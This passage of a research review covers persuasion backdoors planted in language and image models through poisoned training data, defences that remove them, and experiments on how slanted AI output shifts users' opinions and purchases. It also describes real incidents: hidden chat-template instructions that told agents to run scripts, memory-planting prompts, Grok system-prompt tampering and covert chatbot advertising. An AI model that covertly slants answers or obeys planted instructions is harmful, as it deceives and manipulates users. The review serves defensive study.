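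Das and colleagues tested both defences on slanted models in a study of more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, and they tried shares from 5% to 100%. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, the same three that Yan and colleagues used.

Two of the five attacks, the composite attack and EmbedX, need particular trigger words in the prompt. The composite attack spreads its trigger words over different parts of the input, while EmbedX gives several words the same hidden effect. The other three attacks respond to the topic itself. Virtual prompt injection trains the model on slanted answers from GPT-4, supervised fine-tuning trains it on slanted answers from Llama 2, and preference training teaches it to favour a slanted answer over its usual one.

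GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the team divided the ratings by 10. The clean model scored 0.13. The table shows scores for the negative slants, averaged over all topics and poisoning shares. Cells with two numbers show results for two ways of arranging the training answers. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which the clean model scored 0.46.

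| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.29 |

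Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally produce stronger negative slants than trigger words. Most of that advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, in which a more capable model wrote the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning also used topic triggers, but its average was no higher than EmbedX's. The model that writes the training answers may therefore matter more than the type of trigger.

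They also report that most of the attacks grew stronger as the share of poisoned data increased. The score of supervised fine-tuning for OpenAI stayed at or below 0.17 until every training example was poisoned, when it jumped to 0.58. Virtual prompt injection hardly changed. In one arrangement, it scored 0.45 for Biden with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.44 with 100%. This fits the plateau that Yan and colleagues saw at about 1%.

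Preference training produced the highest single score, 0.61 for Biden, but that model's MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.21. Guessing on four-choice questions would give about 0.25, so the attack had badly damaged the model.

### Why praise was harder to plant

The positive slants had little effect. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model's, and preference training made the answers slightly more negative on average. An obvious reason is that Llama 2 already wrote favourably about all three topics, so its score could fall by at most 0.13 but rise by up to 0.87.

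Das and colleagues suspected that praise might also be harder to learn, so they measured how well the clean model predicted the slanted training answers. Its perplexity was 6.1 to 7.5 for the positive answers and 5.4 to 6.0 for the negative ones. Lower perplexity means that the model finds a text more likely, so the negative answers required less change. They also calculated a margin for each prompt:

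margin = log P(negative answer) − log P(positive answer)

The average margin was positive for every topic, from 9.8 for abortion to 21.5 for OpenAI, so the model again gave the negative answers a higher probability. But this measure depends on length, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. At a perplexity of 6, five or six extra tokens in the positive answers would produce a margin of about 10. The perplexity figures are better evidence because they are averaged per token.

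The scale may also hide some of the effect, because a neutral answer and an enthusiastic endorsement could both score close to 0. The instructions to GPT-5 nano define 0 as no negativity and describe such an answer as "positive, or supportive". Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and found that the positive share for abortion roughly doubled. Their result came from a different model, but it suggests a positive slant is possible when the clean model isn't already favourable.

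### What the defences recovered, and at what cost

CROW largely failed against virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack. In one case, it raised the negativity score for Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. The topic trigger can't fully explain this failure, because CROW removed the equally strong slants from supervised fine-tuning. When all the training examples were poisoned, the score for OpenAI fell from 0.58 to 0.10. But that model's MMLU accuracy also fell to 0.30, so CROW may have removed much of the model's knowledge along with the slant.

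CROW could also overcorrect. In one model with a planted positive slant on abortion, it raised the negativity score from 0.15 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the clean model, replacing a barely measurable slant with an obvious negative one.

The cause of the accuracy loss is unclear, because the study gives no result for a clean model after CROW. In Li and Kim's tests on the same 7-billion-parameter model, MMLU accuracy was 42.9% after CROW, compared with 46.4% for the clean model. This loss is smaller than any in the table, so the damage probably depends on the attack and the training data as well as the defence.

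CleanGen brought every attack's average back to 0.13 or 0.14, and MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.44 and 0.48. The paper reports averages of 0.24 and 0.25 for two attacks, but these don't match its individual results. The main drawback was the extra computing. CleanGen has to keep two language models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the overhead.

This was also an unusually favourable test for CleanGen, because the reference model was the clean Llama 2 from which the team had made the slanted models. A defender who has that clean model could use it instead of the suspect one, unless the suspect model has learned something else worth keeping. CleanGen's developers intended it to work with a less capable reference model. The two models' outputs would then also differ because the suspect model is more capable, and the study doesn't show how well CleanGen would distinguish those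 differences from a planted slant.

The additional tests used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Das and colleagues expect newer designs to behave similarly but didn't test any. They also didn't have people check GPT-5 nano's ratings.

### Repairs that start from a known trigger

If the defender knows the trigger, the goal is easy to state. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes it as

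P_repaired(answer | prompt with trigger) ≈ P_suspect(answer | prompt without trigger)

The model should respond as if the trigger weren't there. The method in that paper edits the weights and needs no clean copy. *Simulate and Eliminate* proposes fine-tuning that overwrites the backdoor when the trigger is known.

Training a model to answer as if the trigger were absent makes sense when the trigger is a meaningless string, but not when it is a topic. Removing Biden from a question about Biden leaves nothing to answer. The defender would need fair answers about Biden to train on, and somebody would have to decide what is fair. A clean model could supply those answers, but the defender might then be able to use that model instead of repairing the other one.

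Several defences deliberately plant a backdoor when the hidden one's trigger is unknown. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* observes that backdoors with different triggers cause similar changes inside a model when they serve the same task, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. The defender therefore plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to ignore that trigger, which should also weaken the hidden backdoor. The defender must still know roughly what the hidden backdoor does. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar two-stage method and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards. *Lethe* instead trains a separate model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's, which dilutes the backdoor.

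A simpler defence is activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a fixed direction while it writes. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built without the trigger worked no better than a random one. Using the trigger to build the direction did better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

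### The removal method in the November 2026 news

On 8 November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that researchers had found three ways to disable hidden commands in language models. According to the article, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined") (Antipov, 2026), the commands' success rates fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. One method removes the backdoor's influence from an add-on's weights. Another steers the backdoor into a separate block of the model during training, so that the developer can switch the block off before release. The third, from a paper by Li and Kim that had been public since March, is for defenders who don't know the trigger and don't have a clean copy of the model.

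Li and Kim first looked for the part of the model that holds a backdoor. A language model's layers contain attention modules, which move information between words, and feed-forward modules, which process each word's vector separately. The backdoor still worked after the researchers undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention modules, but it disappeared after they undid the changes to the feed-forward modules. They had to do this in at least 12 consecutive layers because the model had stored the backdoor many times over. This redundancy may help explain why light retraining leaves so much of a backdoor in place.

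The repair has four steps:

1. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns an invented backdoor along with some clean data, and the other learns only the clean data.
2. The defender subtracts the weights of the second copy from those of the first. Both started from the same suspect model, so the original backdoor largely cancels out, and the difference shows what learning a backdoor does to the weights.
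3. The defender scores each part of the feed-forward modules and resets the parts with the highest scores.
4. A short round of fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples restores the model's fluency.

With Δ_i,j as the difference for part j in pair i, N as the number of pairs and λ as a small constant, the score is

s_j = average over pairs of ‖Δ_i,j‖ + λ · average over pairs i < k of max{0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j)}

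The first term is large if learning a backdoor changes that part a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim compare this to exposing an immune system to several variants of a virus so that it learns what they share.

The table shows average success rates over five attacks when the defender could change all the weights. The averages were recalculated from the individual results because two of the paper's averages don't match those results.

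| Backdoor and model size | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tone, 7 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Changed tone, 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal to answer, 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Refusal to answer, 13 billion | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

The method performed much better than CROW, but the starting rates for tone were low because two of the five attacks barely worked even without a defence. When the backdoor was in an add-on, the average was between 0.9% and 12.9%.

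The comparison with immunity may be less apt than it sounds, because agreement between variants, which is central to the analogy, contributed almost nothing to removing the backdoor in one test on refusals. The backdoor still worked 10.7% of the time with the full score, 10.3% with the first term alone, and 77.0% with only the second term, which covers agreement. Including agreement slightly reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. Using several variants did help remove the backdoor, as the success rate with a single pair was 40.9%.

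Li and Kim report on their project page a loss of ability of about 0% for repaired add-ons. The repaired 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the clean model. But it scored 5.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which grades written conversation, compared with 6.3 for the clean model. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

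For hidden persuasion, the bigger gap is that Li and Kim didn't test whether the method removes a fluent, mildly unfavourable account of a politician that appears whenever a user mentions that politician. In the printed example of a change of tone, the made-up word "BadMagic" triggers an insult, and the six invented backdoors are of the same kind. Li and Kim include virtual prompt injection in their list of attacks, but they assume throughout that the attacker inserts a trigger into the prompt. Their models also date from 2023.

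### Repairing an image generator

To repair a backdoored denoiser, the defender has to change its weights. One option is concept erasure, which teaches a generator to stop responding to a chosen word or idea. To erase a known trigger, the defender keeps a frozen copy of the denoiser and trains the original to reduce

‖ε_new(noisy picture, prompt with trigger) − ε_frozen(noisy picture, prompt without trigger)‖²

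This defence reverses the training that planted the BadT2I backdoor. The denoiser learns to treat a request for a dog that contains the trigger as an ordinary request for a dog. The defender has to know the trigger but not what it adds to the picture.

BAGM's trigger "coffee" poses the same difficulty for the defender as questions about Biden, because a request for coffee has to mention coffee. Erasing the brand instead would require knowing which brand the attacker had planted. It might also fail, because the user never types "Starbucks", and a generator could stop responding to that name but still draw the logo whenever someone asks for coffee. If the erasure did remove the logo itself, users who wanted a Starbucks cup could no longer get one.

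Retraining on clean pictures requires no such knowledge, but it works slowly. Naseh and colleagues still found a raised bias rate after retraining on 50,000 clean pictures. This may be partly because their trigger pairs are rare: a random 50,000 captions from LAION-400M would most likely include none with both "Einstein" and "writing". A defender who knew the pair could retrain on pictures of Einstein writing without a top hat, and would probably need far fewer. "Coffee" is common enough that ordinary training data should contain many unbranded cups, which might weaken that backdoor.

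The defender may be able to find the trigger first. NDDL, the 2026 detector by Li and colleagues, can search a suspicious prompt by replacing one word at a time with words that carry little meaning. It calculates

C_i = S(prompt) − median of S(prompt with word i replaced)

where S is the detector's suspicion score. If the score drops sharply when a word disappears, NDDL marks that word as part of the trigger. This could suit composite triggers, because replacing either "president" or "writing" should switch off the backdoor, but it works only if the detector has flagged the prompt in the first place. NDDL doesn't repair the weights. A service could delete the marked word and generate the picture again, which would be harmless for an invisible character but would leave a user who asked for coffee with something else.

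## What slanted text and images do to people's views

Removing a planted slant can reduce a model's accuracy or take a lot of computing, so a defender would want to know how much harm the slant does if left in place. The attack studies can't be used to estimate that harm because they measured what models produce. When they involved people, it was to judge things like whether an answer was coherent or a logo was visible. Naseh and colleagues call it crucial to investigate how biased pictures affect users' beliefs, but they leave this to future work. No study since appears to have shown people the output of a backdoored model and measured whether their views changed.

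Naseh and colleagues cite experiments with biased writing assistants as evidence that hidden bias can influence people. Those experiments, along with others on chatbots, shopping and AI-generated pictures, are the nearest substitute for testing backdoored models on people. In most of them, the researchers gave an ordinary model a hidden instruction, which can produce the same output as a backdoor.

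### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant ran on the language model GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. The task took about six minutes on average.

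People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in favour of social media as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Answers to a survey afterwards also shifted. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This suggests that people were not only accepting suggestions because it was quicker than writing their own sentences.

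Researchers often express such a shift as an effect size, d:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

In the survey, the effect size (d) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Psychologists usually call effects of this size small. If opinions followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that the typical user of the favourable assistant thought better of social media than about 59% of the people who wrote alone, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

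Most participants did not notice the bias. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Most also did not guess the study's purpose, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Jakesch and colleagues designed their experiment in a way that made an effect easier to detect. They wanted to explore how much influence was possible, so they made the slant strong. Raters found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. They also chose a topic on which people were unlikely to have firm views. They asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced the answers, and they did not check whether the shift lasted.

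*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others dealt with some of these weaknesses. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose AI assistant suggested text favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help, and their opinions moved less. A backdoor that slants summaries or chatbot answers may therefore have less effect than one that slants writing suggestions, because people mostly just read summaries and answers.

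About 30% of the people who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They decided for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so they may differ from the people who wrote alone. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position than average. That makes their shift harder to dismiss as a result of self-selection.

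In the other experiment, the team measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used a biased assistant shifted from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not shift. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the effect. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. These experiments also measured only short-term effects.

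### Reading a slanted answer

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a customer review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute the difference to a positive tone that the models added without anyone having planted it. The summaries may also have been shorter and clearer than the originals, which could explain part of the effect. A test of a spun summariser, like the ones Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained, would therefore have to compare it with a clean summariser, because comparing it with the original text would count the ordinary effects of summarising as part of the attack.

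Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, tested something closer to a real attack. They tampered with a few of the documents that a system looks up before it answers, which slanted its answers to controversial questions without any change to the model itself. They report that the opinions in the answers shifted by 50% on average towards the attacker's side, and that users' views shifted by 20%. The two percentages measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the slant users absorbed.

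Chatbots can also change political views by arguing openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had received no warning about the model.

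This is a large change for a short conversation, but some of it may not be persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a belief at least moderately, and such people tend to give a less extreme answer when asked again, even if nothing happens in between. Every group had the conversation, so the experiment can't show how large this shift was. It also measured opinions right after the conversation.

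The model in this experiment argued openly for a position that the facts supported. A planted slant might instead leave out a politician's achievements or choose a harsher word, and the user might never notice. That could make the slant less persuasive, because it offers fewer arguments, or more persuasive, because people don't resist it. The writing experiments suggest that unnoticed persuasion has some effect, but they don't compare it with open persuasion.

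### Steering a purchase

The largest measured effects of hidden slant come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

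The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book. The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
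| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and placing these books first raised that rate little, if at all. Persuasion had a larger effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

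The chatbot in the bottom row most resembles a backdoor, because it had to hide what it was doing. It raised the share of choices that were sponsored books by about 14 percentage points over the chatbot that only placed those books first. Concealment weakened the effect, since the chatbot that persuaded more openly raised the share by about 34 points.

The labels made less difference than Salvi and colleagues had predicted. The rate at which participants chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors of the two rates, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

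These percentages probably overstate what a backdoor would do to an important purchase. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and about two-thirds did, so most of them can't have cared much about the choice. They also had no reason to prefer the unsponsored books, since the researchers had assigned sponsorship at random. Someone who is buying a car or already has a favourite brand would presumably be harder to steer.

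Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, also conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. People can miss openly disclosed advertising too. In the experiment in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), some participants used a chatbot whose advertisements carried a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Of these participants, 27 noticed the disclosure, 4 clicked on it and 29 did neither. About 18 participants mentioned the advertising to the chatbot, and most asked it to answer without the advertisements. One complained that the chatbot had tried to mislead them with something technically true, as slanted text also does.

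People recognise promotion much more easily when they can compare answers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven kinds of manipulative chatbot behaviour. For each kind, participants saw a manipulative answer beside a neutral one and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. In the brand favouritism example, a user asks what colour of light helps people fall asleep, and the chatbot adds a list of night lights with prices. Thirty-one participants recognised this as manipulation. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, which many took for ordinary politeness.

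By contrast, only 22.3% of Salvi and colleagues' participants reported any bias after talking with the persuasive chatbot. The list of night lights was more blatant than a warm description of a book, and the interviewers had asked directly about manipulation. The interviewees also had a neutral answer for comparison, which someone using a backdoored model normally lacks. Shi and colleagues measured whether people recognised manipulation, not whether it changed what they thought or bought. Some participants preferred answers they had recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting or convenient.

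### Biased pictures

The closest experiment on images used an unmodified generator. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then tested whether such pictures change people's idea of who does this job.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each trial, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 trials, one group looked at the AI-generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the first task.

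White men's share of choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that saw the managers and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46), but with so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave a similar result.

Glickman and Sharot told participants that an AI model had made the pictures, but they don't report whether anyone noticed the bias or felt its influence. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from a biased algorithm, an accurate one and a noisy one. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

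The result is hard to apply to Naseh and colleagues' attack for two reasons. First, people already chose white men most often before they saw the pictures, so the pictures strengthened an existing association. Pictures of a president in a red tie or Einstein in a top hat would have to create a new one. Second, the control group saw no pictures of managers. To isolate a backdoor's effect, researchers would have to compare people who saw a backdoored model's pictures with people who saw a clean model's pictures of the same subject.

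A brand backdoor might work through familiarity alone. People tend to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing about it, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc demonstrated it in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) with nonsense words, invented Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces. Participants saw some of these up to 25 times and generally rated the ones they saw more often more favourably.

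Jang and colleagues rely on this effect when they expect people to warm to an unknown company's logo. The effect fits their attack better than BAGM, whose developers also hoped to change how users feel about a brand, because most people have already seen the McDonald's logo thousands of times and a few more sightings should add little. Zajonc's participants were also looking directly at the words and faces, whereas someone checking whether a generated backpack looks right may pay no attention to the small mark on its pocket.

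Cristel Russell, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Product Placements in Television Shows* (2002), found that people remembered a product better when its prominence didn't match its role in the plot, but that a product that fitted the plot was more persuasive. Viewers discounted products that seemed out of place. By this reasoning, a Starbucks logo on a coffee cup should be more persuasive than one pasted into the corner of a picture. But a television audience watches a story somebody else made, whereas the user of an image generator has asked for a particular picture and may inspect it for mistakes.

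### How a trigger changes the effect

Everyone in the treated groups of these experiments encountered the bias. A backdoor reaches only people who use the trigger, so its average effect across all users is smaller. Suppose that a slant shifts the people who see it by a d of 0.2, about as much as the writing assistant did, but only one user in five ever sees it. The average shift across all users is then 0.04. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each of two equal groups:

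n = 16 / d²

A study needs 400 people per group to detect a d of 0.2 and 10,000 to detect a d of 0.04. A survey of all the model's users could easily miss the slant's effect, even though it was as large for some of them as in the experiments.

The people who use a trigger aren't a random sample either. Someone who asks a chatbot about Joe Biden probably follows politics and already has an opinion of him, so they should be harder to sway than Jakesch and colleagues' participants. A commercial trigger may reach people who are easier to influence. Someone who asks a chatbot where to get fast food is about to make a choice, much like the people choosing an e-book, so a planted recommendation for McDonald's would reach them while they are deciding. Someone who asks for a picture of a burger may only need an illustration for a menu and not be deciding where to eat.

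A backdoored model's bias would often be weaker than the bias in the experiments, too. The poisoned Alpaca model answered 44.5% of requests about Biden negatively, whereas the writing assistant supported its side in 86% of complete sentences. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots could also adapt their arguments to what a shopper said over several turns. Published attacks on language models mostly planted and tested slants in single answers, so it is unclear how well a backdoored model would keep up a sales pitch over a conversation.

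### Repetition, and what happens when people notice

Many biased answers over several months may matter more than one. Glickman and Sharot found that influence can build up even within a single session. Their participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement saw the answer of an AI model that leaned towards "sad". Over 300 trials, the share of "sad" judgements rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave each judgement before they saw the AI's answer, so they had learned the bias rather than just copied the answers.

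A backdoor would rarely supply 300 examples in a row. If weeks pass between triggered answers, each small shift might fade before the next, or other sources might counteract it. Repetition can also work against the attacker, because people sometimes tire of things they see too often, and each example gives them another chance to spot the pattern. None of the experiments tracked opinions long enough to show which of these effects would dominate.

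If people notice the slant, the evidence so far suggests that its influence weakens but doesn't reverse. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants before the conversation that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. In the group given the stronger warning, agreement with the economic belief fell by 0.86 points instead of 1.20, so the warning removed 28% of the effect. In the transcripts, these people wrote and argued more. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

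This differs from the writing experiments, where warnings had no measurable effect. A warning about a rival party may give people a stronger motive to resist than a general notice that an AI model is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a milder message that described bias in AI models without saying whom it favoured. People who saw it changed their minds more than those who saw either partisan warning. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot's stated case than to resist a partial sentence suggested as they write.

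After participants made their choice, Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again whether to keep the book or take the dollar. Among people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. About one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up, and the rest apparently still liked their choice.

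A company caught paying for a backdoor might fare worse. The e-book readers had no company to blame, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random. But someone who learned that a coffee chain had secretly paid to alter their image generator might turn against the chain, the generator's developer or both. If many people reacted this way, news of the backdoor could hurt the brand more than the hidden logos had helped it, but none of these experiments tested this.

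### Counting exposures

What researchers can calculate from the attack studies is how many more biased outputs people would receive. With varied prompts, Naseh and colleagues' bald president in a red tie appeared in 12.0% of the clean model's triggered pictures and 64.6% of the backdoored model's. For 10,000 triggered pictures,

extra biased pictures = 10,000 × (0.646 − 0.120) = 5,260

The clean model would produce 1,200 such pictures, and the backdoored model produces 6,460. The trigger pair is so rare in prompts that only a very popular generator would reach 10,000 triggered pictures.

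The number of additional people who see the bias is smaller than the number of extra biased pictures. Suppose 2,500 users each make four of these pictures, and the chance of the bald president and red tie is the same for every picture. With the clean model, a user's chance of seeing at least one biased picture is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. With the backdoored model, it is 1 − 0.354⁴, or about 98%. Roughly 1,460 more people therefore see a biased picture. The remaining extra pictures go to people who see more than one or would have seen one anyway. But if users publish their pictures, a single image could reach thousands of people who never typed the trigger.

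Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds. Some users won't look at the tie, and others will see it without connecting it to any politician or party. Nobody knows how much one picture changes the opinions of those who do make the connection, or how long the change lasts.

Glickman and Sharot's result can't fill this gap. Their d of 0.46 measures how far the average moved after a series of pictures, so multiplying it by 5,260 would be meaningless. The rise from 32.4% to 38.2% is in the share of choices over many trials, not the share of people, so it could mean that a few participants changed many answers or that nearly everyone changed a few.

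## Known cases of hidden influence and the rules that apply

As of 5 December 2026, no public report shows that anyone has planted a backdoor in a deployed model to change what people think or buy. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because outsiders rarely have the clean copy of the model they would need to recognise a mild slant, and nobody appears to have searched released models for these backdoors on a large scale.

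Attackers have planted triggers in public models for purposes other than persuasion. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The scan found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads between them. In some of these, a trigger phrase in the user's message activated a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script, which suggests the attackers wanted control of people's computers. The instruction was in the chat template, a small program stored with the model that formats the conversation before the model reads it. BAGM's surface attack also relied on a rule outside the weights. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face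 has since blocked the five models. The scan looked for suspicious templates and extra data in the files, so it would have missed a slant trained into the weights.

The known cases that come closer to persuasion involve hidden instructions, stored notes, mass-produced web pages and the developer's own training. No one has shown a planted trigger in any of them.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

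On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to innocuous questions on the social network X. Users noticed at once because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt, the hidden text that accompanies every request, at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI did not name the person responsible.

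The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February. Users had found that the reasoning Grok displayed before answering included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval. The February change attracted less attention but was much more like a persuasion backdoor, because it affected only questions about one subject and the answers stayed on topic.

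Both changes were to the prompt, which made them easy to discover and undo. SpaceDaily reported that during the May incident, Grok told a user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. xAI reversed the change and promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts would not expose a slant in the model's weights, because the prompt would look normal.

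Published prompts don't guarantee good behaviour either. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt after the chatbot began using that name in July 2025. The directive, which xAI had added itself, encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Anyone could read the directive, so this was not a case of hidden influence.

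### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking such a button sends the user's own AI assistant a ready-made request for a summary, along with instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so such a note could slant answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

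Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to make an assistant store a note that slants its recommendations. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how often an assistant stored the note or how often a stored note changed a recommendation. The method doesn't change the model's weights. It affects only people who click, and they can remove the slant by deleting the note.

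Among the documented cases, this one is closest in motive to the paid "burger" branding, since ordinary businesses were trying to influence a model's advice by payment or stealth. It also suggests why nobody may have bothered with a backdoor. The 31 companies didn't need a deal with a developer, poisoned training data or access to a model, and Microsoft notes that free tools for making the prompts were available.

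### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly exists to shape the answers of language models.

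It came to wide attention in March 2025, when NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard had asked about topics on which the network was known to have spread falsehoods, so the rate for ordinary news questions would be much lower.

The reports differ on how the claims reached the chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes them as part of the training data, but the NewsGuard passage that Meduza (2025) quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can quickly block websites from a search tool, but removing a claim that a model learned in training may require retraining. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may also find almost nothing except the network's pages, and would then repeat their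 claims without any lasting change to the model.

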